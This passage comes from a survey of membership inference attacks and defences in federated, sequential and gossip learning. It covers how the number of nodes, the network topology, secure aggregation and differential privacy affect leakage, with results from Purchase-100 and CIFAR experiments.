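The more recent comparisons by number of nodes use photographs. In 2026, Bai and colleagues varied the number of clients from 5 to 30 on CIFAR-100, but only with their defence switched on. This shows whether the defence holds up in larger groups, but not how leakage changes without it.

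### How long each node trains before it shares

These experiments differ in the amount of local training at least as much as in the number of nodes. In the federated experiments by Nasr and colleagues, each node made one pass over its data before the server averaged the models. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez used five passes, and Pustozerova and Mayer used 100 or 200. After one pass, a node's model is still close to the shared model when the server averages it with the others. A model that has made 200 passes over 666 records is close to a separate model trained on a very small dataset, and attacks on Purchase-100 work best against such models.

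Salem and colleagues found that attacks on a Purchase-100 model trained in one place improve as the number of training passes grows. In Pustozerova and Mayer's results, with the number of nodes held constant, doubling the passes from 100 to 200 raised the attack's accuracy on the final model in 9 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 5.7 points, and lowered the classifier's test accuracy in 10. The three comparisons in which the attack's accuracy did not rise all had 10 or 15 nodes, where extra local training may also have made the model forget the other nodes' records faster.

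All the comparisons by number of nodes on Purchase split the records at random, so every node has a similar mix of customers, which is seldom true of real groups. Bai and colleagues kept ten nodes and gave them increasingly uneven mixes of CIFAR-100 classes, without any defence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the TPR of the gradient version of FedMIA rose from 12.6% with an even mix to 76.0% with the most uneven one, and its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.96. Some of that increase comes from the labels alone, as in the original tests of FedMIA. A chain of shops with very different customers could therefore be more exposed than a random split of the same number of records among the same number of nodes suggests.

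## Does removing the central server help?

In gossip learning, each node sends its model to its neighbours, whereas in federated averaging it sends it to the server. Removing the server therefore replaces one party that sees every model with many parties that each see a few. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement, largely because they make different assumptions about whom the nodes should distrust.

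### Neighbours in place of a server

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, conclude that gossip learning is no more private than federated learning and is often less private. They trained image classifiers on networks with fixed links, including grids where each node has four neighbours. In each round, every node took one training step on a small batch, sent the resulting model to its neighbours and averaged the models it received with its own. The federated nodes also took one step per round, which made federated averaging equivalent to gossip learning on a fully connected network.

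Pasquini and colleagues consider an attacker who is an ordinary participant and follows the protocol. This participant attacks the models that neighbours send in gossip learning and the averaged model in federated averaging. The two methods learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at equal generalisation gaps. The neighbours' models leaked more membership information, even when the gap was close to zero.

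They attribute this to what they call local generalisation. Suppose nodes form a chain and each averages equally over itself and its neighbours. The second node's update enters the first node's model with a weight of 1/2, while the fifth node's update passes through three other nodes and arrives with a weight of 1/54. A node's model therefore mostly reflects its own records and those of nearby nodes. The difference between gossip and federated learning disappeared once all the models had become nearly identical.

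More neighbours per node make the models agree sooner, but they also give a curious participant more information to use in an attack. The participant can average the models from their other neighbours and subtract the result from the victim's model to roughly isolate the victim's contribution. This worked better than attacking the received model directly when the models were similar, and worse when they were far apart. If the attacker is connected to all of the victim's neighbours, they can calculate exactly which model the victim started the round with, and so recover the victim's gradient. A federated server has the same information. Pasquini and colleagues argue that gossip networks cannot avoid this trade-off, because sparse links expose poorly mixed models and dense links put every participant in a position similar to a server's.

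### The argument from mutual information

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. They measure the leak by mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. They calculate how much an attacker's view reveals about each node's gradient and average this over the nodes.

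In federated learning, the attacker considered here is the server, which sees every gradient. In gossip learning, the attacker is one node, which sees only its neighbours' gradients. If the gradients are independent, the average leak in gossip learning is the server's leak multiplied by the share of possible links that exist. With 150 nodes and five neighbours each, a node sees the gradients of 5 of the 149 others, so the average leak is about 3.4% of the server's. The two leaks are equal only if every node is connected to every other.

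The ranking changes under secure aggregation. A server then sees one sum over all nodes, while a gossip node sees a sum over a few neighbours, which hides each of them less well. Ji and colleagues prove this order for the leak, assuming independent gradients that follow a bell curve:

server ≥ gossip > gossip with secure aggregation ≥ server with secure aggregation.

They also tried to reconstruct training images from the gradients of ten nodes, and the quality of the reconstructions followed the same order.

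The two papers compare different attackers. Pasquini and colleagues show that a curious participant gains access to individual models when the server is removed. Ji and colleagues compare a curious server with the curious participant who replaces it, and who sees less. Switching to gossip learning would therefore reduce privacy for a group of hospitals that trusts a public body to run the server, but might improve it for a group with nobody to trust.

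The average of 3.4% can also mislead because it combines neighbours, whose gradients the attacker sees in full, with other nodes that count as revealing nothing. Pasquini and colleagues point out that many gossip protocols let participants choose their neighbours, so an attacker can connect to a particular victim. There are also more potential attackers, since five parties see each node's model in the example with five neighbours, compared with one under a central server.

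Ji and colleagues object that the earlier study relied on a single type of membership inference attack, which other researchers had found unreliable. When they ran two such attacks on federated and gossip models, the results were inconsistent. This is a fair reason to distrust small differences in measured leakage, but the protocol still sends individual models to neighbours.

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, makes a stronger case for a different kind of peer-to-peer training. The nodes solve a joint optimisation problem under the constraint that they all end up with the same model, instead of averaging models. An attacker learns only sums of several nodes' gradients and differences between a node's gradients in successive rounds. Yu and colleagues prove that this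 method leaks no more than training with a curious server. In their tests, it leaked about as much for logistic regression and less for deep networks. The proof does not cover ordinary gossip averaging.

### Attacks on nodes that are not neighbours

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that a gossip node can learn a great deal about nodes it is not connected to. The attacker in the paper follows the protocol but knows the network's links and averaging weights. The mutual-information calculation assumes that a node learns nothing about nodes it is not connected to.

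Take three nodes in a line, A, B and C, each with a private number that they average repeatedly. A is the attacker and holds 0.5. B first sends A its own number, 0.2. B then averages its number equally with those of A and C, and in the next round sends A the result, 0.5. A can now solve for C's number:

3 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A has never communicated with C, but each further message from B gives A another equation. In a longer line, the later equations involve more distant nodes. El Mrini and colleagues solve all the equations together. Which nodes are exposed depends only on the links and averaging weights, so a group can check its network before training starts.

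Training is harder to attack because each node's gradient changes from round to round and adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues assume that a node's gradient stays roughly constant, treat the changes as noise and find the best-fitting solution. They start the attack when the model is close to convergence, so that the assumption approximately holds. They then use an existing technique to reconstruct the training record from the estimated gradient.

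On a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end, the attack recovered recognisable images from nodes up to 28 links away when the model was a one-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. With a small image network trained on handwritten digits, it reached 26 links. In separate tests with repeated averaging alone, attackers with more neighbours generally exposed a larger share of the network, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

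These conditions favour the attacker. Each node held a single record, the links never changed, and the learning rate had to be very small. A node that makes ten passes over 1,050 Purchase customers between exchanges is much harder to attack. Deciding whether a known record is a member takes less information than reconstructing an unknown one, so distant nodes may still be at some risk. El Mrini and colleagues did not test membership inference. Closer nodes remain better placed to attack. *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the models that nodes exchange, and its privacy guarantee is based on near neighbours receiving more information than distant nodes.

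Secure aggregation between neighbours does not necessarily stop such attacks. El Mrini and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only the sum of the neighbours' messages is in much the same position as one with a single neighbour, like A in the example. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), colluding nodes in unevenly connected networks recovered individual updates despite secure aggregation and then reconstructed training data from them.

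### Which gossip networks leak least?

Touat and colleagues compare ways of running gossip learning, all without a central server. They simulated 150 nodes training on Purchase-100 and three image datasets (60 nodes for CIFAR-100). Each node had 2, 5, 10 or 25 neighbours, which either stayed fixed or changed during training. An observer collected every node's current model at regular intervals and attacked each model separately.

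No real participant sees that much. The observer is a way to measure every node's exposure, wherever the node is in the network. The attack on each model is fairly simple, however, because it does not use earlier rounds or compare nodes.

The attack gives each record a score based on prediction entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. Ordinary entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is confident in the wrong class. The modified version also takes the correct class into account:

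score = −(1 − p) log p − Σ q log(1 − q),

where p is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over the probabilities q of all the other classes. Suppose a model divides its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two classes. The score is 0.02 if the correct class has the 0.9 and 4.1 if it has the 0.1, while ordinary entropy is the same in both cases. The attacker labels a record a member if its score is below a threshold tuned on the victim's own data.

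Touat and colleagues compare two protocols. Nodes are not synchronised, and each wakes up about once per round.

- In Base Gossip, a node that wakes up sends its model to one randomly chosen neighbour. The neighbour immediately averages it with its own model, half and half, and trains the result on its own records.
- In Send-All-Merge-Once (SAMO), a node stores the models it receives. When it wakes up, it averages all of them with its own, trains once and sends the result to all its neighbours.

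When a SAMO node averages its own model with five received models, its own model has a weight of only 1/6. But SAMO requires more communication, because a node with five neighbours sends five models instead of one each time it wakes up.

Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest result across all four datasets, so none is specific to Purchase-100. The last two rows both use SAMO.

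| Network | Best test accuracy | Attack accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Gossip, 5 neighbours | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| SAMO, 5 neighbours | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
| SAMO, 2 fixed neighbours | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| SAMO, 2 changing neighbours | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

SAMO mainly improves test accuracy, which is five or six points higher at both ends of the range. Attack accuracy is only about one point lower, and the TPR hardly differs. Changing neighbours makes a larger difference, reducing the highest TPR from 91.8% to 20.3% and also making the classifiers more accurate.

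Touat and colleagues varied the number of neighbours only on CIFAR-10. More neighbours improved both privacy and accuracy, and the benefit of switching neighbours shrank as their number grew. A network with 10 changing neighbours per node did about as well as one with 25 fixed neighbours per node, while sending 2.5 times fewer models.

This can be reconciled with Pasquini and colleagues' warning about dense networks. Touat and colleagues' observer already sees every model, so extra links cannot add to what the attacker knows. Their results therefore show the benefit of extra links but not the harm of exposing more models to an attacker. Changing neighbours may also let a curious participant receive models from more nodes over time, which El Mrini and colleagues give as a reason why changing networks can sometimes be more vulnerable.

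### The mathematics of mixing

Touat and colleagues explain their results by mixing, which is how quickly repeated averaging brings the nodes' models close to their common mean. In the simplest case, each model has a single parameter and there is no training between rounds. Let θ be the list of the nodes' values and W the averaging matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that node i gives to node j's value. One round of averaging replaces θ with Wθ.

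Some patterns of values keep their shape under averaging and only shrink. The factor by which such a pattern shrinks is an eigenvalue of W. If all nodes hold the same value, averaging changes nothing, so the largest eigenvalue is 1. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, belongs to the pattern of differences that fades most slowly. (Strictly, λ₂ is the second largest in absolute value.) If W is symmetric and each row sums to 1, then

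distance from the mean after T rounds ≤ λ₂^T × distance at the start.

A smaller λ₂ means faster mixing.

Consider 150 nodes in a ring, each averaging equally over itself and its two neighbours. The slowest pattern is a single smooth wave around the ring, with high values on one side and low values on the other. If node i has the value cos(2πi/150), averaging it with its two neighbours multiplies it by

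λ₂ = (1 + 2 cos(2π/150)) / 3 ≈ 0.9994.

Neighbouring nodes hold almost the same value, so averaging barely changes anything. Shrinking the wave tenfold takes about 3,900 rounds, which is log(0.1) / log(λ) for an eigenvalue λ of about 0.9994. Touat and colleagues trained their Purchase-100 models for 250 rounds.

The table extends the calculation to more neighbours. For 5, 10 and 25 neighbours, it uses the typical value for a large random network with k neighbours per node, (1 + 2√(k − 1)) / (k + 1).

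| Neighbours per node | λ₂ | Rounds to shrink differences tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in a single ring | 0.9994 | about 3,900 |
| 5 | about 0.83 | about 13 |
| 10 | about 0.64 | about 5 |
| 25 | about 0.42 | about 3 |
| 149, all connected | 0 | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra links. This fits the finding that changing nodes' neighbours helps most in sparse networks and adds little when each node has many neighbours.

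With fixed neighbours, the differences shrink by the same factor λ₂ each round. Touat and colleagues simulated networks in which all nodes change places at random every round, and found that differences faded much faster. On a ring, a reshuffled node averages its value with those of two random nodes instead of two neighbours with nearly the same value. The typical difference from the mean then falls by a factor of about √3 per round, so a tenfold reduction takes four or five rounds instead of 3,900. In the training runs, a node that woke up only swapped places with one of its neighbours, so mixing was probably slower than in the simulation.

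### Why mixing hides a node's records

If nodes published simple averages of their records, the formula √(d/M) implies that an attack would be about 65% accurate on the average of one node's 1,050 Purchase customers and about 51% accurate on the average over all 150 nodes. Mixing moves each node's model from the first case towards the second.

In real training, each node also adds its own influence in every round. As a simplification, suppose that training shifts a node's model by the same amount each time and that averaging spreads these shifts through the network. After 250 rounds on the fixed ring, a node's own shifts make up about 6% of all the shifts in its model, nine times an equal share of 1/150. With all nodes connected, they make up about 1%, and the excess over an equal share comes almost entirely from the latest round.

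Mixing cannot hide the effect of a node's latest local training, because the node trains just before it sends its model. Even in a perfectly mixed network, a neighbour therefore sees the same thing a federated server would, a shared model changed by one round of that node's training. Pasquini and colleagues' nodes took only one step per round, so once their models agreed, they leaked little more than the federated average. Touat and colleagues' Purchase nodes made ten passes over their data, which exposes much more to an attacker.

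### Uneven labels and early overfitting on Purchase-100

To estimate the risk to the most exposed records, Touat and colleagues gave 1,500 Purchase records false labels and spread them over the nodes, ten to each. A model can fit such a record only by memorising it. They measured the attack's highest true-positive rate on these records at a false-positive rate of 1%. In networks with two neighbours per node, changing the neighbours reduced this rate greatly on Purchase-100, but only slightly on most of the image datasets.

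They also made the purchase styles uneven across nodes, with a smaller β giving a stronger imbalance. With two neighbours per node, the best test accuracy fell from 77.4% with an even mix to 52.4% at β = 0.1, and the attack became more successful throughout training. Training on only a few styles pulls a node's model strongly towards them, so it stands out more from the others. Changing the neighbours helped at every level of imbalance, but never fully made up for the uneven styles.

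In these networks, the generalisation gap did not reliably indicate how much membership information a model leaked. On Purchase-100, models with the same gap could leak very different amounts. Touat and colleagues tracked the models over time in a network with two neighbours per node. The gap peaked early and then narrowed, but the attack remained successful. The researchers suggest that the early peak determines how much the models later leak.

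This pattern is the opposite of the forgetting that seems to occur in sequential training, where as many as 14 other nodes train the model before it returns to the first. A gossip node trains on the same 1,050 customers every time, so its model has little opportunity to forget them. A group that checks only the finished model's generalisation gap could therefore miss most of the problem. Touat and colleagues recommend preventing overfitting from the start, for example with regularisation or a changing learning rate. They used one fixed training configuration per dataset, so their experiments do not show how much this would help.

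## What lowers the leak, and what does it cost in accuracy?

A developer can weaken membership inference by revealing less of a model's output or by changing how the model trains. Shokri and colleagues tried both on an overfitted Purchase-100 network. They restricted the output by returning only the most probable classes, rounding the probabilities, or raising the temperature t. The network divides its final scores by t before turning them into probabilities, so a higher t makes the probabilities more even. They changed the training by using L2 regularisation, which adds λ Σ θ² to the loss, summed over all parameters θ, so that training favours small parameters.

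| Change | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Three most probable classes only | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Temperature 5 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Temperature 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Predicted label only | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The output restrictions don't reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the top class stays the same, but most of them barely reduce the leak. The attacker mainly needs to know whether the highest probability is close to 1, and one decimal place is enough for that. A temperature of 5 turns a split of 0.99 to 0.01 into 0.71 to 0.29, but an attacker who knows t can undo this by raising each probability to the power t and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Returning only the label lowers the attack's accuracy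 to 0.66 if the attacker sends one query per record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues brought it back up to 87% from labels alone by querying 10,000 altered copies of each record.

Regularisation reduces memorisation directly. At λ = 0.001, the classifier's accuracy rose by six points and the attack's fell by fifteen. The attack still identified 86% of members, but its false-positive rate (calculated from its precision and recall) rose from about 15% to about 32%. At λ = 0.01, the attack did little better than guessing, but the classifier was less accurate than without regularisation.

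The improvement at λ = 0.001 came without a loss of accuracy, probably in large part because the original network had 10,000 training records and no regularisation. The 2026 re-test of LiRA used a far more accurate network trained on ten times as much data. There, stronger regularisation also weakened the attack but lowered test accuracy by 1.7 points.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

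Regularisation offers no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Differential privacy does. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let D contain a certain customer and D′ contain somebody else in their place. Let S be the set of all trained models that would lead the attacker to answer "member" for this customer. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for the customer, and the probability on the right is its FPR, so

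TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The argument holds for any attacker, even one who knows every other record, has the model's parameters and has trained any number of shadow models. It also holds for each customer separately, however unusual their purchases.

Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a similar limit on non-members, and the two limits together cap attack accuracy at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table omits δ, which is normally tiny.

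| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 98% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | over 99.99% |
| 25 | no limit | no limit | practically 100% |

At ε = 25 the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, so the guarantee would permit an attack that catches every member and wrongly flags one non-member in a billion.

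The δ term allows for rare failures and has to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of training records. A program that publishes one randomly chosen training record in full is not private, but it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes each step as follows.

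1. Calculate the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a set length C shrinks to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to the total.
4. Update the parameters, and let a program called a privacy accountant work out how much of the ε budget the training has used so far.

Clipping limits how much one record can influence the model. Suppose the clipping limit C is 1, an ordinary customer's gradient has length 0.5 and an unusual customer's has length 20. After clipping, the unusual customer has twice the ordinary one's influence instead of 40 times. The added noise then hides each record's remaining influence.

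The noise also hides some of what the network should learn. If C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, then in a network with 1.3 million parameters the noise has a total length of about 1,140, whereas 100 clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 100. Training can still work because noise from different steps partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradients keeps pointing in similar directions. But more steps use more of the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of the steps add up. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (Bayram, Belabbas and Başar, 2026) describes a gossip protocol that works this way, so a node that contributes ten updates at ε = 1 each ends with ε = 10.

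Better accounting gives a smaller ε for the same noise, so a model can meet a given ε with less noise. *That which we call private* (2019) trained a logistic regression on Purchase-100 at ε = 100. The model reached 11%, 34% or 92% of the training accuracy of a non-private one, apparently depending on the accounting method. An attack that compares each record's loss with the average training loss caught 5.9%, 6.1% and 8.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, close to guessing in all three cases.

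Neural networks trained with a meaningful ε have lost a lot of accuracy. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) trained a Purchase-100 network at ε = 4 and got a test accuracy of 56.0%. On this task and the Texas hospital data, accuracy was 13.2 to 27.5 points lower than with undefended training. The larger loss was almost certainly on Purchase-100, because Texas classifiers seldom score much above 50% even without a defense. The best single-query attack was 52.8% accurate, although the guarantee at ε = 4 allows up to 98%.

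That gap between 52.8% and 98% could mean either that DP-SGD protects records better than anyone can prove or that the attacks were weak. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) investigated this with networks trained on Purchase, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, at ε from 1 to 10. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, ordinary membership inference had a TPR of 1.7% at an FPR of 0.2%, a ratio of 8.5, while the guarantee allows up to 55. But the proof assumes a far more powerful attacker, who may see every noisy training step, so a stronger attack could come closer to the limit.

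A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In the version above, D and D′ differ in one customer's row. If a group instead wants to hide whether a whole node took part, D and D′ differ in everything that node holds, and the node or the server clips the node's complete update instead of each record's gradient. If the nodes are phones, one person owns all the data on a node and should want the whole node protected. If they are shops with a thousand customers each, protecting single rows is closer to what the customers need, unless one customer has many rows. Protecting a whole node takes much more noise relative to the node's contribution, so accuracy stays acceptable only when the group has many nodes.

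### Fewer passes between exchanges

Nodes that train together can also train alone for less time between exchanges. For example, they can split a hundred passes over the data into a hundred rounds of one local pass instead of ten rounds of ten, which keeps each node's model closer to the shared one. This probably matters most in the early rounds, because Touat and colleagues found that early overfitting causes a lasting leak in gossip learning.

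There is little direct evidence. In Pustozerova and Mayer's sequential training on Purchase data, nodes that made 100 passes per turn instead of 200 mostly leaked less and produced better classifiers, but they also trained half as long in total.

More rounds require more communication. A model with 1.3 million parameters takes up about 5 megabytes, so each node uploads about half a gigabyte over a hundred rounds, compared with 50 megabytes over ten. A curious server also receives a hundred snapshots instead of ten, and attacks such as FedMIA are effective mostly because they combine snapshots. Shorter local training should therefore help more against an attacker who sees one model than against a server that keeps them all.

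### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the nodes' updates. Each pair of nodes agrees on a random number, which one node adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose nodes A, B and C have updates 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the random numbers are 7 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. Then A sends 0.2 + 7 − 4 = 3.2, B sends 0.5 − 7 + 3 = −3.5, and C sends −0.1 + 4 − 3 = 0.9. The messages look random, but they add up to 0.6, the sum of the original updates.

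An attack on a single masked message fails. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, the precision of an attack on CIFAR-10 nodes fell from between 60.6% and 70.4% to about 50% once the nodes masked their models. The masks cancel, so the classifier loses no accuracy apart from small rounding effects.

The sum itself still carries information. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, consider a server that has to decide which of two possible updates a node sent, and treat the other nodes' updates as noise that hides the answer. With many nodes this noise is nearly normal, and the server's success depends on the distance Δ between the two candidates, measured against the spread of the noise:

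TPR = Φ(Δ + Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a value and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the parameters are independent and all nodes' updates vary equally, two randomly drawn candidates have a Δ of about √(2d/n), for d parameters and n other nodes. With 149 other nodes and 600 parameters, Δ is 2.8, and the server would reach a TPR of about 70% at an FPR of 1%. Extra nodes add noise, but extra parameters add evidence, and networks have far more parameters than groups have nodes.

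Real parameters are correlated, so the formula overcounts the independent clues. Ngo and colleagues therefore also tested the attack on updates from classifiers of census records and handwritten digits. The server could keep both false positives and misses low in a single round. The server's task is easier than membership inference in one respect, because it already has two complete candidate updates. To test one customer this way, it would have to know nearly everything else the node holds.

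Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many nodes take part and whichever masking protocol they use. The server sends different models to different nodes. If the other nodes' models produce no useful update, the sum contains only the victim's update.

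Even when the sum is computed correctly, it becomes a model that participants receive and outsiders may query. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about medical data, where secure aggregation hides each hospital's message but does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor. Secure aggregation would therefore limit a curious server to roughly what a curious participant sees, which is only the averaged model, and would not weaken the participant's attack.

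Differential privacy limits the leakage that secure aggregation doesn't prevent, and secure aggregation reduces the noise each node must add. If n nodes each add independent noise and the server sees only the sum, the combined noise protects every node, so each can add about 1/√n as much as it would need alone, or about a twelfth for 150 nodes. Some projects still omit the noise. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for gene-expression data, calls the two techniques complementary, but relies on secure aggregation and looks for settings that seem safe when tested with attacks.

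### Noise in networks without a server

Touat and colleagues ran gossip learning with DP-SGD on Purchase-100, with each node clipping gradients and adding noise as it trained. Their software clips each record's gradient, so the privacy guarantee presumably covers one customer rather than a whole node. Stricter privacy budgets lowered both the classifiers' accuracy and the attack's success, most clearly below ε = 25. Networks whose nodes changed neighbours did better than fixed networks. At ε = 50, their models were more accurate and the attack was less successful than in fixed networks at ε = 25.

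The better network had the larger ε, which means a weaker privacy guarantee. But neither ε limits an attack at any useful false-positive rate, so the measured differences come from the practical effects of clipping, noise and mixing. The ε calculation did not count any protection from mixing.

A large ε can leave a detectable leak when training has a server. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports results from a 2025 exercise by the US standards agency NIST. Four nodes trained classifiers of soybean coat colour from 125,767 gene variants, either without protection, at ε = 200 or at ε = 10. The attacker was the server, colluding with one node. An attack that combined seven simpler attacks with the loss still found members at ε = 200, where a LiRA baseline failed. It beat every baseline at ε = 200 and without protection,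 but the paper does not report the same for ε = 10. The nodes had few plants and many variants, which encourages overfitting, so the exercise was a hard test for the defence.

In *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, Koskela and Kulkarni analyze whether gossip averaging itself can count towards the privacy guarantee. Their nodes add normal noise to every update, and an observer reads one node's messages for T rounds. The noise needed for a given ε is proportional to the sensitivity, which measures how much one record can affect everything the observer sees. The sensitivity is √(T/n) if a trusted server reveals only the average over n nodes, and √T if the observer sees each node's own noisy updates. For 150 nodes and 250 rounds, these values are 1.3 and 15.8.

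Koskela and Kulkarni prove that gossip matches the trusted server, up to a constant that does not grow with T, when the averaging weights satisfy a condition that a group can check in advance for each pair of observer and target. In random networks of 50 nodes with enough links, every pair they sampled met the condition. In rings, it fails for nodes that are close together. By their formula, in a ring of 150 nodes it fails for at least the 24 nearest nodes on either side, including the neighbours best placed to attack.

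The proof covers networks with fixed links, synchronized nodes, and an observer at one node, so it does not apply directly to Touat and colleagues' setup, in which nodes change neighbours. It also assumes that the other nodes actually add their noise.

### Defences that nodes coordinate

Nodes can also agree to add noise that cancels out in the average. Bai and colleagues built this into CoFedMID, a three-part defence for a coalition of nodes, such as several hospitals under one administration, inside a larger federated group.

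- In each round, every coalition member trains only on some of the classes. The members' choices overlap as little as possible and together cover all classes, and the number of classes per member shrinks as training goes on.
- From the records that this leaves out, each member brings back a few that improve the model most, with a penalty on overconfident predictions for them.
- Each member adds noise to the last layers of its model before sending it. The noise values cancel in the weighted average. With two members of equal size, one adds 0.1 where the other subtracts 0.1.

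Bai and colleagues tested the defence on photographs, not on tables such as Purchase. In the experiment below, five of ten nodes used a defence while training on CIFAR-100, where the undefended classifier was 46% accurate. The middle column shows the result of the most successful of seven attacks against each defence, since a real attacker would choose that one.

| Defence | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Change in test accuracy |
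|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | none |
| DP-SGD | 16.9% | −5 points |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two records) | 14.9% | −6 points |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss above a floor) | 16.4% | about 0 |
| HAMP (trains for less confident predictions and scrambles the probabilities) | 15.0% | −10 points |
| CoFedMID | 4.2% | −3 points |

Each of the older defences reduced the success of some attacks, but none worked against all seven. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to mixed groups, in which only some nodes defend themselves. The defended nodes' members behave differently from records that undefended nodes hold, and an attacker can exploit the difference. When all ten nodes defended themselves, CoFedMID lowered accuracy by 4 points and DP-SGD by 16. DP-SGD limited the gradient version of FedMIA to an AUC of 0.53, but SeqMIA, which tracks the model's response to a record through training,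 reached 0.98.

CoFedMID has no formal guarantee. In the published description, each member adds a single value to all the parameters it perturbs, which a server might be able to estimate and subtract. Bai and colleagues tested an attacker who identifies the coalition and attacks its combined model, where the noise has already cancelled. On CIFAR-100 the AUCs stayed low, but with five defenders the defence made the gradient version of FedMIA stronger at the error rates that matter for accusing individuals. The attack identified 5.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.5% without any defence.

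### Records that the averages miss

The figures for CoFedMID and its rivals are averages over records, and a defence can do well on average while leaving the most exposed people unprotected. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10 for this failure. Checking every photograph separately would require training thousands of models, so they used canaries, which are planted records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. For most defences, these were 500 photographs with random wrong labels. They trained 64 models per defence, each on a random half of the canaries, and ran LiRA or an attack adapted to the defence.

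How much HAMP appears to leak can depend heavily on the test. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) introduced HAMP and reported that it lowered accuracy by 0.46% on average, compared with 23.84% for DP-SGD at ε = 4. It also reported a TPR of 0.8% against HAMP at an FPR of 0.1%. In Aerni and colleagues' set-up, LiRA had a TPR of 2.1%. HAMP hides the model's confidence by scrambling the probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the predicted label is unchanged and an attacker can use that instead. An attack that used the labels of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph nearly tripled the TPR. On the mislabelled canaries, attacks had TPRs of 30% or more against both HAMP and RelaxLoss.

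*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* proposed a defence called SELENA, which failed in a less obvious way. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them, using for each record only the predictions of models that had not trained on it. It leaked moderately on the canaries, with a TPR of 13.8%. However, it protects each record separately. If a mislabelled photograph has a near-copy in the training set, the models that predict for the copy may have trained on the mislabelled original, and they pass the wrong label on to the final model. With such copies the TPR rose to 52.7%, although the copy was in the training set only half the time.

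A defence's privacy ranking could change depending on whether leakage was measured on average or on canaries. Data-free distillation, which trains the final model only on synthetic images, looked like one of the most private defences on average, but its true positive rate (TPR) on canaries was 72.2%, the second worst.

Aerni and colleagues then compared these defences with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy instead of for a meaningful ε. Its ε was above 3,000 at 88% test accuracy and above 100 million at 91%, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. DP-SGD still protected the canaries better than any other defence of similar accuracy, for which the attack's TPR was at least 5.5 times as high. A likely reason is that clipping limits the influence of the records that would otherwise affect the model most, while the proof must also cover an attacker who sees every training step. The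 protection failed when they tuned DP-SGD to reach about 92%. SELENA and data-free distillation reached 92% to 93%, but leaked far more. If Feldman is right that the last few points of accuracy require memorising rare records, no defence can combine the highest accuracy with low leakage.

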